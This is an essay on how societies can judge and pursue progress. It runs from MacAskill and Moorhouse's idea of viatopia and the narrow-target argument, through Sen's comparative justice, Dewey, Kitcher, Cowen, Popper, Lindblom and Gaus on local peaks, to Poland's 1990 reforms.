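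People could miss it by getting the treatment of digital minds wrong. They might own such minds as they now own software, and a huge population could then live much worse than necessary. Or they might give digital minds the vote and soon be outnumbered, which would be a disaster if human values have some special importance. People could also be wrong about what makes a life go well, and fill the universe with blissful machines that have no friendships or achievements. But if conscious experience is all that matters, a future full of friendship and achievement might be wasteful.

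MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that often no choice is safe on every reasonable view, and the division of space is an example. If whoever arrives first can claim a star system, a few people may end up with nearly everything. If everyone gets an equal share, much of it may go to people who waste it. Some environmentalists would want most of the cosmos left as a nature preserve, but others would think this wastes most of what it could hold. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't say which view is right.

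They suggest that a single flaw could do so much damage because the value of a future might be the product of several factors. Suppose there are five, including happiness, freedom and diversity, each scored between 0 and 1. A future that scores 1 on four of them and 0.1 on the fifth has an average score of 0.82, but the product is 0.1. Even a future that scores 0.9 on all five has a value of about 0.59.

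In their toy model, the five scores are independent and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The average future is worth about 0.03, and a future better than three-quarters of the others is worth 0.034. The essay's example uses a future at the 99.9th percentile, which is worth 0.48. A future at the 99.99th percentile, the level in the definition of viatopia, is worth about 0.64, and only about six futures in a thousand are worth at least half that.

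These results assume that the five factors are independent and that their scores multiply. A society wise enough to get one factor right may well get the others right, and if all five scores always moved together, about 13% of futures would reach half the value of the best. If the scores were added instead of multiplied, most futures would reach that level. MacAskill and Moorhouse support multiplication by pointing to people whose severe depression or chronic pain spoils an otherwise good life. The argument is convincing for depression, but it is less obvious that a happy and free society would lose nearly all its value by being too uniform.

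The model also can't represent futures worse than extinction, because numbers between 0 and 1 never multiply to a negative number. People might create such a future by spreading suffering animals to other planets or tormenting vast numbers of digital minds. A cruel society would do more harm as it gained power, but in the model it could at worst waste its opportunities. Harms need to be counted separately, because if the model just allowed negative scores, two terrible factors would multiply to a good result.

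The definition of viatopia can include negative values and doesn't depend on the toy model. A society with a 70% chance of 0.9 and a 30% chance of extinction has an expected value of 0.63 and qualifies. If the 30% chance is instead of a future worth −0.5, the expected value falls to 0.48 and the society no longer qualifies.

### Does a good future have to be enormous?

Another argument for the narrow target is based on the size of the reachable universe. On some moral views, such as the utilitarianism that adds up everyone's happiness, value grows in proportion to the resources that people use well. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on these views an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. Even reaching every galaxy might not be enough, because the best uses of resources may be far better than almost all the others.

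MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a near-best future is hard to reach even on most views where value has a ceiling and one happy solar system already comes close to it. This is because most of these views cap good and bad separately. Suppose that one flourishing star system gets more than halfway to the ceiling on good, and one miserable system gets equally far towards the limit on bad. A civilisation spread across 10^22 stars could then lose more than half its value because of misery around a single star. The exceptions are views that subtract the bad from the good before applying the ceiling. Excellent futures can be common on those views, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think they have other serious problems.

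The proportional view also ranks a one-in-100,000 chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, far above a guaranteed common-sense utopia. MacAskill and Moorhouse grant that this can seem fanatical. A reader could reasonably trust their intuition against the gamble more than the proportional view, and would then think the target is wider than Forethought's essay concludes.

A future can also be excellent without being near-best. The *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* includes one contributor's observation that a world achieving a tiny fraction of what is possible could still be vastly better than ours, and that all its joy and discovery would be real.

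### Safety is not enough

If the target were wide, viatopia would be a much less useful idea. MacAskill said in the interview that people would then probably reach one anyway. If the target is narrow, a society can escape every catastrophe and still miss it. Forethought's *Better Futures* (2025), the series that includes the narrow-target essay, treats the expected value of the future as roughly the chance of survival multiplied by the value of the future if people survive. MacAskill once put the value if people survive below 1% of what it could be. He now puts it at 5–10%, so even certain survival would give an expected value of no more than 10% of what it could be. A viatopia has to raise that at least fivefold.

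Earlier aims of this kind put more weight on safety. In 2013, the philosopher Nick Bostrom recommended seeking a sustainable trajectory instead of a sustainable state. He meant a path of development with a good chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, on which people would also get better at recognising what is valuable and steering towards it. Ord's existential security, the goal of the first phase of his plan, means that existential risk is low and stays low. A society could be secure in this sense and still never come near the best future. Ord relies on the later phases of his plan to prevent that, whereas a society must already have good odds of avoiding it to count as a viatopia.

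Bostrom also proposed Maxipok, the principle that people who care equally about all generations should make reducing existential risk their only priority. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that this would make sense if likely futures were either extremely good or nearly worthless. That might be true, for example, if any surviving society was almost sure to converge on a near-best form.

### Three routes

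A narrow target isn't necessarily hard to hit. As MacAskill and Moorhouse point out in Forethought's essay on convergence and compromise, very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, but aircraft are common because engineers aim at flight. MacAskill distinguishes three routes to a near-best future:

- **It comes easily.** Technology and freedom, along with the end of obvious evils such as poverty and dictatorship, are enough.
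- **People converge.** Most people with power come to hold the right values and act on them.
- **Groups trade.** Only some people hold the right values, but they get most of what they want by bargaining with everyone else.

The argument for a narrow target counts against the first route. People already agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom, but this gives the second route little support, because these things are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has them, people will have to choose between purposes, and a life designed for the greatest pleasure may look nothing like one designed to satisfy a person's wishes. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to two people walking from the same spot in slightly different directions, who are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

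AI advisers could correct factual mistakes and bad logic, but people who start with different values might still reach different conclusions. If there is an objective moral truth, it may seem alien to most people, and they may ignore it or prefer not to learn it. If there isn't one, there is no particular reason to expect everyone to reach the same conclusions after reflection.

MacAskill thinks the most likely failure is that people will hear an argument for vegetarianism or for giving to charity, agree with it and do nothing. Wealth doesn't seem to change this much. Billionaires together own about $16 trillion, which might earn $800 billion a year, and they give away around $50 billion, or 6% of that income. He thinks large parts of humanity might still come to agree if something about certain experiences makes anyone who has them recognise that they are good, but he wouldn't rely on it.

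The choice of route affects which societies count as viatopias. If reflection reliably leads people to the right values, even a world dictator might find them, and MacAskill and Moorhouse were surprised by how many readers of their drafts believed this. Some people who worry about existential risk favour concentrating power because each additional group with dangerous technology could cause a catastrophe. MacAskill takes that argument seriously, but he thinks any single ruler would probably have the wrong values and, with no equals to argue with, would be unlikely to improve them. He also expects the struggle for supreme power to favour people like Stalin and Mao. If the route is trade, power has to stay widely spread, because otherwise the people with the right values may have nothing to bargain with.

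### Trade and its limits

MacAskill favours trade because nobody has to decide in advance whose values are right. Suppose one group cares only about what happens nearby and another wants as many happy lives as possible, wherever they are. The first group can keep the Milky Way while the second takes the other galaxies, and each gets nearly everything it wants without persuading the other. A small minority could also do well through trade if the majority's wishes took few resources to satisfy.

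The engineer Eric Drexler makes a related case for what he calls Paretotopia. He argues that AI could create such abundance that everyone would get vastly more of what they want by cooperating, and that for most people, the arrival of this abundance matters far more than the size of their share. If the world economy grew a thousandfold, a person with 1% of it would be ten times richer than someone who owned all of today's economy. But Drexler judges outcomes by whether people get what they want, so a Paretotopia is a viatopia only if some of the people with a share use it to pursue the best possible future, or trade with others who do.

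Another kind of bargain could get mostly selfish people to support a common good. Suppose a million people each care a great deal about themselves and very slightly about some common good. None of them would pay for it alone. But each might vote for a tax of one dollar on everyone, because they would give up only a dollar and get a million dollars' worth of the good. Each would do better still, though, if everyone else paid and they didn't. With advanced technology, people might remove their concern for the common good from their minds to avoid paying. MacAskill sees this as a reason to have something like a government that can make everyone contribute, but he isn't sure one would be needed. In a very large universe, he suggests, a person's decision to pay could be evidence that vast numbers of similar people far away are paying too, and under some theories of rational choice, that is a reason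 to pay. He considers parts of this argument controversial and wouldn't put much weight on it.

Trade achieves much less between groups that want everything for slightly different purposes. Imagine that two groups each control half the universe and want to fill all of it with happy lives, but have different ideas of happiness. If each sees no value in the other's version, each gets a future it values at 0.5. They could both do better by filling the universe with a mixed form of life, but only if both valued that future above 0.5. MacAskill guesses that the best lives on either view would usually be far better than any mixture. In that case, the value of the future depends on how much the people with the right values controlled before the bargaining.

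His biggest worry about trade is extortion. If animal advocates paid farmers to close factory farms, somebody could threaten to open the cruellest farm imaginable unless the advocates paid them too. The advocates would struggle to tell that person from a farmer who had planned to open one anyway. They would have to either give up resources or see animals suffer because of the threat. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of what they have even if no threat were ever carried out.

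Carrying out threats could destroy much of a future's value even if it took few resources. Suppose people use 95% of their resources ideally and 5% to carry out threats, and each unit of harm cancels out ten units of good. If an ideal future is worth 1, this one is worth 0.95 minus 0.5, or 0.45, and a society certain to reach it falls just short of being a viatopia.

A law against extortion is the natural remedy, but MacAskill and Moorhouse aren't sure that every group would agree to one or that it would last. They have not studied the problem closely, and others have published little about it, partly because discussing threats in public can make them more likely.

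## Can people tell that a change is an improvement without knowing the best?

MacAskill's definition of viatopia compares a society's prospects with the best future it could feasibly reach. The economist Amartya Sen thinks people can usually choose between policies without such a standard. In his lecture *The Idea of Justice*, Sen (2008) points out that knowing Everest is the highest mountain doesn't help anyone compare the heights of Kilimanjaro and Mount McKinley.

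In *The Idea of Justice*, Sen (2009) criticises political philosophers, including Rawls and Nozick, who begin by describing a perfectly just society. He argues that such a description is neither necessary nor sufficient for choosing policies. People who campaigned against slavery could see that abolition would make the world less unjust without agreeing on what a perfect world would be like. Even when people know the ideal, closeness to it is a poor guide. Someone who likes red wine best may still prefer white wine to a mixture of the two, although the mixture is more like red.

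### Three health policies

Suppose a government can build public clinics, subsidise employer-provided insurance, or assign everyone a doctor and make treatment compulsory. Its advisers score each policy from 0 to 10 for its effects on health, freedom and equality.

| Policy | Health | Freedom | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public clinics | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Job-based insurance | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Compulsory care | 9 | 3 | 8 |
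| A perfect policy | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Clinics score higher than job-based insurance on all three measures, which economists call dominance. Anyone who wants more of each good and cares about nothing else must prefer the clinics, whether they care mostly about health or mostly about freedom.

Dominance can't rank clinics against compulsory care, because compulsory care is better for health and equality but worse for freedom. To compare them, people have to decide how much each good matters. Suppose they take a weighted average of the scores, and split the weight they don't give to freedom equally between health and equality. Clinics average 6 whatever the weights, and compulsory care averages more than 6 as long as freedom gets less than about 45% of the weight. People who give freedom from 10% to 40% would therefore all choose compulsory care, without having to agree on an exact weight. Someone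 who gives it 60% would choose the clinics.

Comparing both policies with the perfect one doesn't help, because which is closer depends on how people add up the shortfalls. With simple addition, compulsory care is closer, falling short by 10 points to the clinics' 12. But one huge shortfall may be worse than several moderate ones. If people square each shortfall before adding, so that large ones count for more, clinics are closer, with a total of 48 to compulsory care's 54. The perfect policy scores 10 on everything under either method, so knowing the perfect policy doesn't help people choose between the methods.

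Sen calls a ranking with gaps a partial ordering. He expects some gaps to be permanent, because people will never have all the information they need and good reasons can conflict. *Unlocatable Justice* (Bénicourt, 2010) quotes Sen's account of how a group can arrive at a partial ordering even if every member has a complete ranking. The group's ordering contains only the comparisons that all members agree on. In the example, everyone agrees that clinics are better than job-based insurance, and that may be all they agree on.

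This method is most convincing when a reform makes nobody worse off. Sen compares the United States of the time, where more than 40 million people had no medical insurance, with an otherwise identical country that had solved this problem. Almost anyone can rank those two, but a real government has to raise the money from somebody. Abolition made slaveholders worse off, so people who called it an improvement had to decide that those losses counted for little or nothing.

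### Standards and ideals

Bénicourt objects that mountains are too easy a case, because everyone agrees to compare them by height, whereas people disagree about what to measure in questions of justice. She cites Mill's view that people can compare alternatives only if they have a standard.

She is right that people need a standard, but a standard doesn't have to include an ideal. We can tell that 7 is greater than 5 even though there is no greatest number. The advisers who scored the health policies needed to know what makes people healthier, but not what the healthiest possible population would be like.

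Robeyns (2010), in *Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice*, gives a harder comparison. One welfare state has low taxes and plenty of jobs, but many of those jobs are exploitative and leave people poor. Another has higher taxes, a decent minimum wage and good benefits, but more people spend years out of work. Robeyns thinks anyone who ranks these two has to rely on principles of perfect justice, such as an account of equal opportunity, but she allows such principles to be vague and incomplete. Sen was arguing that people don't need a description of a whole perfect society, and someone can believe in equal opportunity without having one.

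Robeyns's argument about injustices that people deny is stronger. Many citizens of liberal countries believe that women already have full equality. A critic might answer that employers interview fewer women than men with the same qualifications, and that a society where this stopped would be better. That is only a comparison. But if the citizens reply that the difference isn't unjust, the critic has to defend a principle, perhaps that a person's sex should make no difference to who gets an interview. This does describe perfection, though only for one small part of life. (Robeyns also argues that the better of two steps can lead to a worse position later, but that is a different problem from telling which step is better.)

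### A flute that keeps changing hands

Sen illustrates permanent disagreement with three children who quarrel over a flute. Anne is the only one who can play it, Bob is so poor that he has no toys, and Carla made it. Sen thinks that each child has a serious claim, and that an impartial judge could side with any of them.

People who can't agree might take a vote, but Condorcet discovered in the eighteenth century that majority votes can contradict each other. Suppose one judge ranks the children Anne, Bob, Carla, another ranks them Bob, Carla, Anne, and a third ranks them Carla, Anne, Bob. If Carla has the flute, two of the three judges will vote to give it to Bob. Two will then vote to move it from Bob to Anne, and two to move it from Anne back to Carla. A majority considers each transfer an improvement, but after three transfers Carla has the flute again.

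Sen acknowledges that comparing options in pairs doesn't always identify a best one. It is sure to do so only if people can rank every pair, the rankings never form a circle, and the number of options is finite. So a society that wants to keep improving indefinitely needs a way to make each comparison, and its comparisons must be consistent. Otherwise it could make a series of changes, judge each one an improvement, and end up where it started.

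### Dewey's burglar

John Dewey had a similar dispute with his critics. In his 1916 book *Democracy and Education*, he argued that education is growth and has no purpose beyond more growth. A few years later he also called growth the only moral end. In the book's chapter *Education as Conservative and Progressive*, he described learning as a constant reconstruction of experience that is as valuable in childhood as in adult life. On this view, children aren't preparing for a finished state called adulthood, because adults should still be growing too.

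Critics replied that people can grow in bad directions, since a burglar may become very good at burglary. In *Experience and Education* (1938), Dewey answered that growth in one direction counts only if it leads to further growth in others. He asked whether becoming an expert burglar opens up new opportunities or shuts them off, and left the answer to his readers. He also described a spoilt child who learns to expect other people to satisfy every whim. This makes the child bad at anything that takes effort, and makes later learning harder.

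This answer works for many burglars, who have to hide what they do from most people they meet and may spend years in prison. But suppose a burglar studies chemistry, languages and art history to plan better burglaries, never gets caught, and develops a love of Flemish painting. Her career has opened up one interest after another, so by Dewey's test she may be doing better than a surgeon who spent fifteen years mastering a single operation and gave up everything else.

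Dewey could say that burglary hinders the growth of its victims. That is a better reason to condemn it, but it assumes that everybody's growth matters, which doesn't follow from the idea of growth. Dewey does offer a value of this kind earlier in the same chapter, where he thinks the ultimate reason to prefer democracy to autocracy is that it gives more people a better quality of experience. His test for the burglar depends on this value, though he doesn't mention it there, so the critics were right that growth alone is not enough. Still, this value gives him a standard for comparing ways of life without describing a final one.

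Ralston, in *A More Practical Pedagogical Ideal*, reports that the philosopher Richard Rorty thought it a mistake even to ask for a criterion of growth, because any criterion people can state now will limit the future to what they can already imagine. This is a good reason to avoid a fixed picture of the educated person. But without any criterion, Dewey cannot explain what is wrong with the burglar's growth. Hildreth (2011), in *What Good is Growth?*, reads Dewey as giving citizens criteria for judging their own schools and institutions, rather than a goal set from outside. On this reading Dewey is close to Sen, who also leaves much of the weighing to public discussion.

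### Progress away from problems

Philip Kitcher, a philosopher who builds on Dewey's work, distinguishes progress "to" a goal from progress "from" a problem. A traveller makes progress to a city as the distance shrinks. A doctor who cures an infection makes progress from a problem, and needs no idea of perfect health. Kitcher thinks science advances in the second way, as scientists overcome the limits of the theories they have, rather than by approaching a complete and true account of nature, as many people imagine.

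He applies the same idea to morality. In *The Ethical Project* (2011) he argues that people invented moral rules, perhaps 50,000 years ago, to deal with the trouble caused when group members failed to care about one another. Later generations improved the rules as they found new failures.

But people disagree about what counts as a problem. Slaves complained about slavery, and slaveholders complained about abolitionists. In his later book *Moral Progress* (2021), Kitcher proposes a test for such complaints. He imagines a conversation that includes everyone affected, relies on the best available information, and requires participants to try to understand one another's lives. If they would conclude that a situation ought to change, it counts as a problem. Real societies can't hold this conversation, but they can get closer to it by listening to people they have ignored.

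Kitcher's test deals with slavery better than Freinacht's requirement that a change be mutually desirable, which might have given slaveholders a veto. Slaveholders take part in Kitcher's conversation, but they have to think seriously about what it is like to be a slave. The test is harder to apply when those affected can't or don't complain. Women who have always been told to expect little may not object to their position. Somebody would have to speak for chickens, and the other participants might dispute what that person said.

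Kitcher does not rely on a final state, but the imagined conversation is still an ideal, because it describes the best way to decide what needs to change. Two people who accept it can still disagree about what the participants would conclude. They also need a way to compare problems. Kelly emphasises that solutions often cause new problems, and a drug that cures an infection but damages the heart is progress only if the infection was worse than the damage.

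In *Reconstruction in Moral Philosophy?*, Braddock and Rosenberg (2012) doubt that long-term moral progress of the kind Kitcher needs is likely. He needs it because, on his account, a moral rule is true, roughly, if people would adopt it while making progress and keep it through all later progress. If progress doesn't continue, this account of truth is hard to defend. But people might still be able to recognise that ending slavery was an improvement.

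### Counting options

A number that anyone could look up would make all this much easier. Kelly, for example, treats an increase in people's options as progress, and options seem easy to count. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, considered how to rank sets of options by the freedom they offer. They proposed three conditions, each of which sounds reasonable:

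- People who have only one option each are equally free, whatever those options are.
- Having two options gives a person more freedom than having only one of them.
- If the same new option becomes available to two people who didn't have it before, this doesn't change which of them is freer.

They proved that only one consistent ranking satisfies all three conditions. In that ranking, the person with more options is always freer, and people with the same number are equally free.

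An example with transport shows why. By the first condition, someone who can only take the train is as free as someone who can only cycle. By the third, they remain equally free if both can also take the bus, so having the train and the bus is as good as having the bicycle and the bus. Similarly, someone who has only the bus is as free as someone who has only a car, and they remain equally free if both get a bicycle, so the bus and the bicycle are as good as the car and the bicycle. The train and the bus are therefore as good as the car and the bicycle, although the two pairs have no option in common. The same reasoning shows that any two options are as good as any other two. By the second condition, any two are better than any one, and repeating these steps extends the result to larger sets.

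Simple counting gives trivial options as much weight as important ones. Suppose one commuter can take only the train and another can drive only a red car. They are equally free. Now give each of them a blue car. According to the third condition they must still be equally free, although the first can now choose between a train and a car, while the second can choose only the colour of a car. Counting also implies that a country with one political party and forty kinds of toothpaste offers more freedom than a country with ten parties and ten kinds of toothpaste. Pattanaik and Xu call simple counting naive. Their theorem is useful mainly as a warning that anyone who rejects the result has to give up at least one condition that seemed harmless.

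Economists have tried to fix the measure by counting only options that a person might have reason to choose, or by measuring how different the options are. *Ranking Sets of Objects*, by Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, surveys the large literature on such rankings. They can handle the blue car, but somebody first has to decide which options are worth having or which differences matter, so the measure can't replace those judgements. A devout person and an atheist, for example, may disagree about whether a tenth church adds anything to a town that has nine.

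### Wealth Plus

The economist Tyler Cowen proposes a different measure in *Stubborn Attachments* (2018). "Wealth Plus" adds leisure, unpaid work at home and the benefits of a good natural environment to what ordinary statistics of national output count. Cowen wants societies to maximize the sustainable growth of Wealth Plus while respecting human rights, which he treats as nearly absolute.

His main argument, like Kelly's, relies on compounding. If two countries start equally rich and one grows by 2% a year while the other grows by 1%, the first will be more than seven times as rich as the second after two centuries. Cowen expects differences of this size to outweigh most disagreements about values, because the richer society will eventually be able to afford better health, more leisure and more help for the poor. In the example of the three health policies, the one with the fastest growth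 would then eventually overtake the others on every measure and so dominate them.

That works only for goods that increase with wealth. A chicken's suffering lowers Wealth Plus only if people are willing to pay to prevent it, and richer countries have tended to eat more meat. Wealth Plus also leaves out rights, so people have to agree on those before they can use it. They may disagree, for example, about whether a minimum wage violates the freedom to make contracts or is something workers have a right to. The word "sustain" is also a problem, because people can't tell from this year's figures whether growth will last.

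The philosopher Agnes Callard thinks Cowen's view favours the status quo. Utilitarians have argued that rich people should give away their wealth until it would do no more good in the hands of the poor. Cowen's concern for people in the distant future, who stand to gain most from growth, weakens this case for giving now. Cowen answered in Cato Unbound's *We Have Lost Our Way in a Fundamental Manner* that there is no reason to think present policies already maximize sustainable growth, so his rule could require radical change. Joshua Kim, another critic in the exchange, supports public education and a higher minimum wage. He doubts that helping the poor today slows growth and wants Cowen to justify that assumption. Cowen and Kim could agree on how to measure progress and still disagree about the minimum wage, because they disagree about its effects.

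Cowen also argues in his reply to Cato Unbound that different people's lives are either comparable or not. If they aren't, nobody can rank societies meaningfully, and if they are, sustainable growth decides which society is better. Sen's partial ordering allows a third possibility, that people may be able to rank some societies but not others. And even if lives are comparable, faster growth doesn't automatically make a society better. Someone who judges societies by how their poorest members live might choose a country that grows more slowly but takes better care of its poor, at least until the other country's poor catch up.

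### What people can still disagree about

Suppose the delegates to the talks on space resources all accept Sen's method. They compare drafts they could actually adopt and score each on how much investment it would attract, how much poorer countries would receive and how much it would leave for later generations. They should all support any amendment that raises all three scores.

Delegates can still disagree about what belongs on the list. The three measures leave out the wish to keep the Moon untouched for its own sake, so a delegate who holds it may see an amendment that improves all three as vandalism. Delegates who accept the list can disagree about the weights, as people did over compulsory care. Others may refuse to weigh some things at all. If they believe that nobody may own any part of the Moon, no amount of investment will persuade them to allow it.

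Even if the delegates agreed on which draft was the most just, they might not agree on which to adopt. *On Sen on comparative justice* argues that if values are as varied as Sen believes, justice is only one of them. One delegate might accept a less just treaty because it made war less likely, while another would think it gave up too much justice.

These disagreements will matter more as the talks go on. Amendments that improve a draft on every measure are the easiest to pass, so the delegates will probably pass them first. Once none are left, any change that raises one score will lower another, and the delegates will not be able to tell from the scores alone whether it is an improvement.

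## Does improving one step at a time get stuck?

Even after the delegates have adopted every amendment they agree is an improvement, a very different treaty might still be far better. Whether they should then try a more sweeping change depends on how much people can know about untried arrangements. Karl Popper, a philosopher of science, thought people knew far too little to redesign a whole society.

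### One institution at a time

Popper compared two kinds of reformer in a 1940 lecture, *Ideal and Reality in Society*. The utopian engineer draws up a blueprint of the whole ideal society and then looks for a way to build it. The piecemeal engineer looks for the most urgent evils and fights them one at a time, with plans for single institutions such as health insurance or arbitration courts. In *Karl Popper on rewrites*, leontrolski (2022) reproduced the lecture as a lesson for software developers who want to start again from scratch.

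Popper's main argument is that people can learn from small mistakes. If a new insurance scheme fails, the damage is limited, officials can see roughly what went wrong, and they can adjust or repeal it. If a government changes everything at once, nobody can tell which change caused which result. The government will also have trouble hearing about bad results, because rebuilding a society hurts many people for a long time and the planners have to ignore a lot of complaints, including some reasonable ones. The work will probably outlast the planners, and if their successors have a different ideal, the steps already taken may lead away from it.

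Defenders of large plans reply that nobody can test socialism in a single village. Popper agrees, but points out that a new tax or a penal reform is a small experiment within ordinary society. The defenders also argue that engineers design whole factories on paper. Popper answers that engineers can do this only because they have already made and corrected many mistakes in earlier factories.

In *We can work it out*, J. McKenzie Alexander (2024) points out that Popper's only reason for saying people cannot have the knowledge to plan a whole society is that they lack experience, which they could try to get. The Soviet Union did try, but its planners judged success partly by how much raw material factories used, and in 1957 Khrushchev complained that chandeliers had become heavy enough to rip out of the ceiling. Alexander concludes that Popper was probably right, though for a poor reason. The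 Soviet failure is weaker evidence for Popper's claim than it looks, because paranoid leaders also did a great deal of damage.

### Muddling through

The political scientist Charles Lindblom defended small steps on the more practical ground that officials can rarely do anything else. In *The Science of "Muddling" Through*, Lindblom (1959) imagines an administrator responsible for inflation. To be thorough, the administrator would list every relevant value, from full employment to the protection of small savings, and work out how much of each was worth giving up for the others. He would then compare every possible policy, including abolishing markets and abolishing all controls. Lindblom thinks people can do this only for very simple problems. A real administrator picks one or two goals, such as steady prices, and compares a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, expecting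 to deal with the same problem again later.

This method doesn't require people to settle their values in advance. They find out how much unemployment they would accept for steadier prices by choosing between actual policies. People with different values can also support the same policy. In Lindblom's example, American liberals wanted to extend old-age insurance because they favoured welfare programmes, while conservatives wanted to extend it because it would weaken unions' demands for private pensions. He treated such agreement as the practical test of a good policy. He relied on rival agencies and interest groups to defend values an official overlooked, but this works badly for people without a lobby, such as future generations.

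Lindblom admitted that an official might miss an excellent policy simply because no series of small changes would lead to it from the present one.

### Six arrangements in a line

Suppose a society can organise itself in six ways, and each differs from the next by one reform.

| Arrangement | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value per year | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 9 |

A reformer who starts at A and accepts only gains will move to B and stop there, because A and C are both worse. B is a local peak, meaning that no small change improves it, although a distant position is better. Even a reformer who considered two reforms at a time would stay at B, because D is also worse. They would have to look three reforms ahead to find the better position.

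If the society spends five years each at C, D and E, those 15 years have a total value of 60, compared with 75 if it had stayed at B. It makes up the difference in less than four years at F. But the people who gain may not be the ones who suffered, since someone who is old when the society reaches D may never see F.

Local peaks exist because institutions affect one another. If the benefit of each reform didn't depend on a society's other institutions, people could make the reforms in any order and every gain would bring them closer to the best arrangement. The biologist Stuart Kauffman modeled this kind of dependence with a system of N parts, in which each part's contribution depends on K of the others. When K is 0, there is only one peak. As K increases, the landscape usually has more peaks, of different heights.

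### Simmons and Gaus on the value of an ideal

Sen's remark that nobody needs Everest to compare two other mountains doesn't help the reformer at B, who can already tell that B is better than C. The political philosopher A. John Simmons (2010), in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory*, argues that the height of a lesser peak matters conclusively only if that peak lies on a feasible route to the highest. A reformer who knows about F can see the move to C as a step towards it. Without an ideal, the reformer couldn't distinguish that move from a loss that leads nowhere, such as going back to A. Simmons also requires each step to be morally permissible, politically possible and likely to work, so he doesn't think the ideal justifies every loss.

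Gerald Gaus replied to arguments of this kind in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016). He thinks people can estimate how well a society would work if it closely resembled their own, but know very little about very different ones. They therefore often have to choose between a fairly certain gain from a small change and an ideal whose value they are guessing. Gaus (2018) illustrates this with a society where officials decide on public goods, such as roads, and markets decide everything else. A group of market socialists gives this society a score of 50. They give 100 to their ideal society, where citizens would vote on public goods, incomes and jobs, and only private goods would be left to the market.

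The socialists could start by putting public goods to a vote. This would make the society more like their ideal, but if rich people can buy influence over the vote, its score might fall to 40. Or they could let officials set incomes, which might raise the score to 60 but isn't part of the ideal. Gaus asks how they can be sure their ideal would score 100 when they can't estimate the scores of the arrangements in between. He expects they would drastically revise their ideal as they got closer to it. If they always took the local gain instead, the ideal would never affect what they did.

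The same doubt applies to F. Suppose it might be worth only 1. If p is the chance that it is worth 9, its expected value is 9p + 1(1 − p), which is more than 5 only if p is greater than one half. People also lose 15 units during the crossing. If they expect to spend 20 years at F, p has to be above about 59% to make up for that loss.

This calculation assumes that the society can't leave F. If F turned out to be worth 1 and people could go back to E, they would end up with 6, which is better than staying at B. Gaus could reply that E is also far from B, so its value is uncertain too. Still, people need to know less before they leave B if they can turn back.

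In *Replies to critics*, Estlund (2020) argues that people might know the principles of a perfectly just society without knowing its institutions. He also objects to defining justice as whatever is best given how people will in fact behave. By that definition, a society would be just if its institutions were perfectly suited to widespread, incurable racism. This objection gives people at B a good reason not to be satisfied with it, but doesn't help them decide whether to go through C. It therefore supports searching for alternatives more than setting off towards a particular one. According to a review from the Niskanen Center, a think tank, Gaus concludes that Sen is more right than wrong.

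The landscape metaphor also leaves things out. Wiens (2017) warns that a metaphor can hide parts of a subject if people let it define the whole. In the example, everyone agrees on the value of each arrangement, and the values never change. But people who care more about freedom may see peaks in different places from people who care more about equality. A new technology might also raise the value of C from 4 to 6, letting the society leave B without any loss.

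### Ways off a local peak

One way to avoid the crossing is to run several experiments in parallel. Suppose six provinces each begin at a different one of the six arrangements, and each keeps moving to its better neighbour until it can't improve. The provinces that begin at A, B and C end at B, and the other three end at F. People at B can then see how F works before they decide whether to copy it. This is Nozick's filtering on a small scale. It depends on varied starting points, because six provinces that all began at A would all end at B. A province may also succeed for reasons the others can't reproduce, such as an oil field.

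Gaus gives a similar example about manufacturing. Most of a company's research teams should make slight changes to the existing product, but a few should try something radical. Otherwise the company may end up with a perfect Betamax video recorder while somebody else develops laser discs.

It can also help if people look at the problem in different ways. Arrangements that seem far apart to someone who counts changes in the law may seem close to someone who asks who controls incomes, and the second person might propose going straight from B to E. But people with very different outlooks often can't understand each other's proposals. Gaus hopes that ideas will pass between them through intermediaries. An evangelical Christian and a radical atheist who each think the other is deluded might still learn from each other through a Catholic scientist and a broad-minded secular one.

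J. McKenzie Alexander proposes dealing with linked problems together and accepting that things may get worse for a while. He argues that Popper offered a false choice between solving single problems and rebuilding everything. That criticism is fair, and a society that could make three reforms on the same day would skip C and D. But it would have to choose the right three. A country with 20 institutions that can each take two forms has 20 possible single changes, 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three. Alexander says his approach improves the chance of finding the best arrangement, but whether it does depends on how well people can judge these sets of changes in advance.

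Trying a package for a limited period would reduce the harm from a wrong choice, but people behave differently when they know a reform is temporary. Few would give up a job because of a guaranteed income that ended in two years, so the trial wouldn't show how people would respond to a permanent one. Popper adds that a large experiment creates powerful interests in its success, which makes it harder to abandon.

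The sociologist Amitai Etzioni proposed another middle way, mixed scanning, in 1967. He compared it to watching the weather with two cameras, one that covers the whole sky in little detail and one that examines the places where the first has found something unusual. A government would occasionally survey its large options and make a fundamental decision, using small steps to prepare for that decision or carry it out. Etzioni (2016), in *Mixed Scanning Model of Decision Making in Organizations*, adds that the balance between the two levels should change with the situation. During the energy crisis of the 1970s, he accepted that small steps might suit a democracy in most circumstances, but wrote that "to try to muddle through a hurricane is folly".

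Mixed scanning would at least make the reformer at B look for F from time to time. But it doesn't solve Gaus's problem, because a broad survey gives the least detail about the arrangements people know least about.

### Poland in 1990

Alexander's examples of broad reform are Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal and the British welfare reforms after the Second World War. Neither clearly shows a temporary loss, because many people benefited as soon as they received relief payments or free medical care. Poland's move to a market economy is a better example. In August 1989, the last communist government freed food prices while wages were still linked to inflation. By October, prices were rising by more than 50% a month. Freeing prices might have been sensible as part of broader reforms, but on its own it made things worse.

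In January 1990, Poland's new government freed most of the prices still under state control, cut subsidies, opened up foreign trade and made the currency convertible, all nearly at once. National output fell by almost a fifth in two years, and unemployment rose from almost nothing to about 16% by the end of 1993. Growth returned in 1992, output passed its 1989 level in 1996, and the country didn't have another year of recession until 2020.

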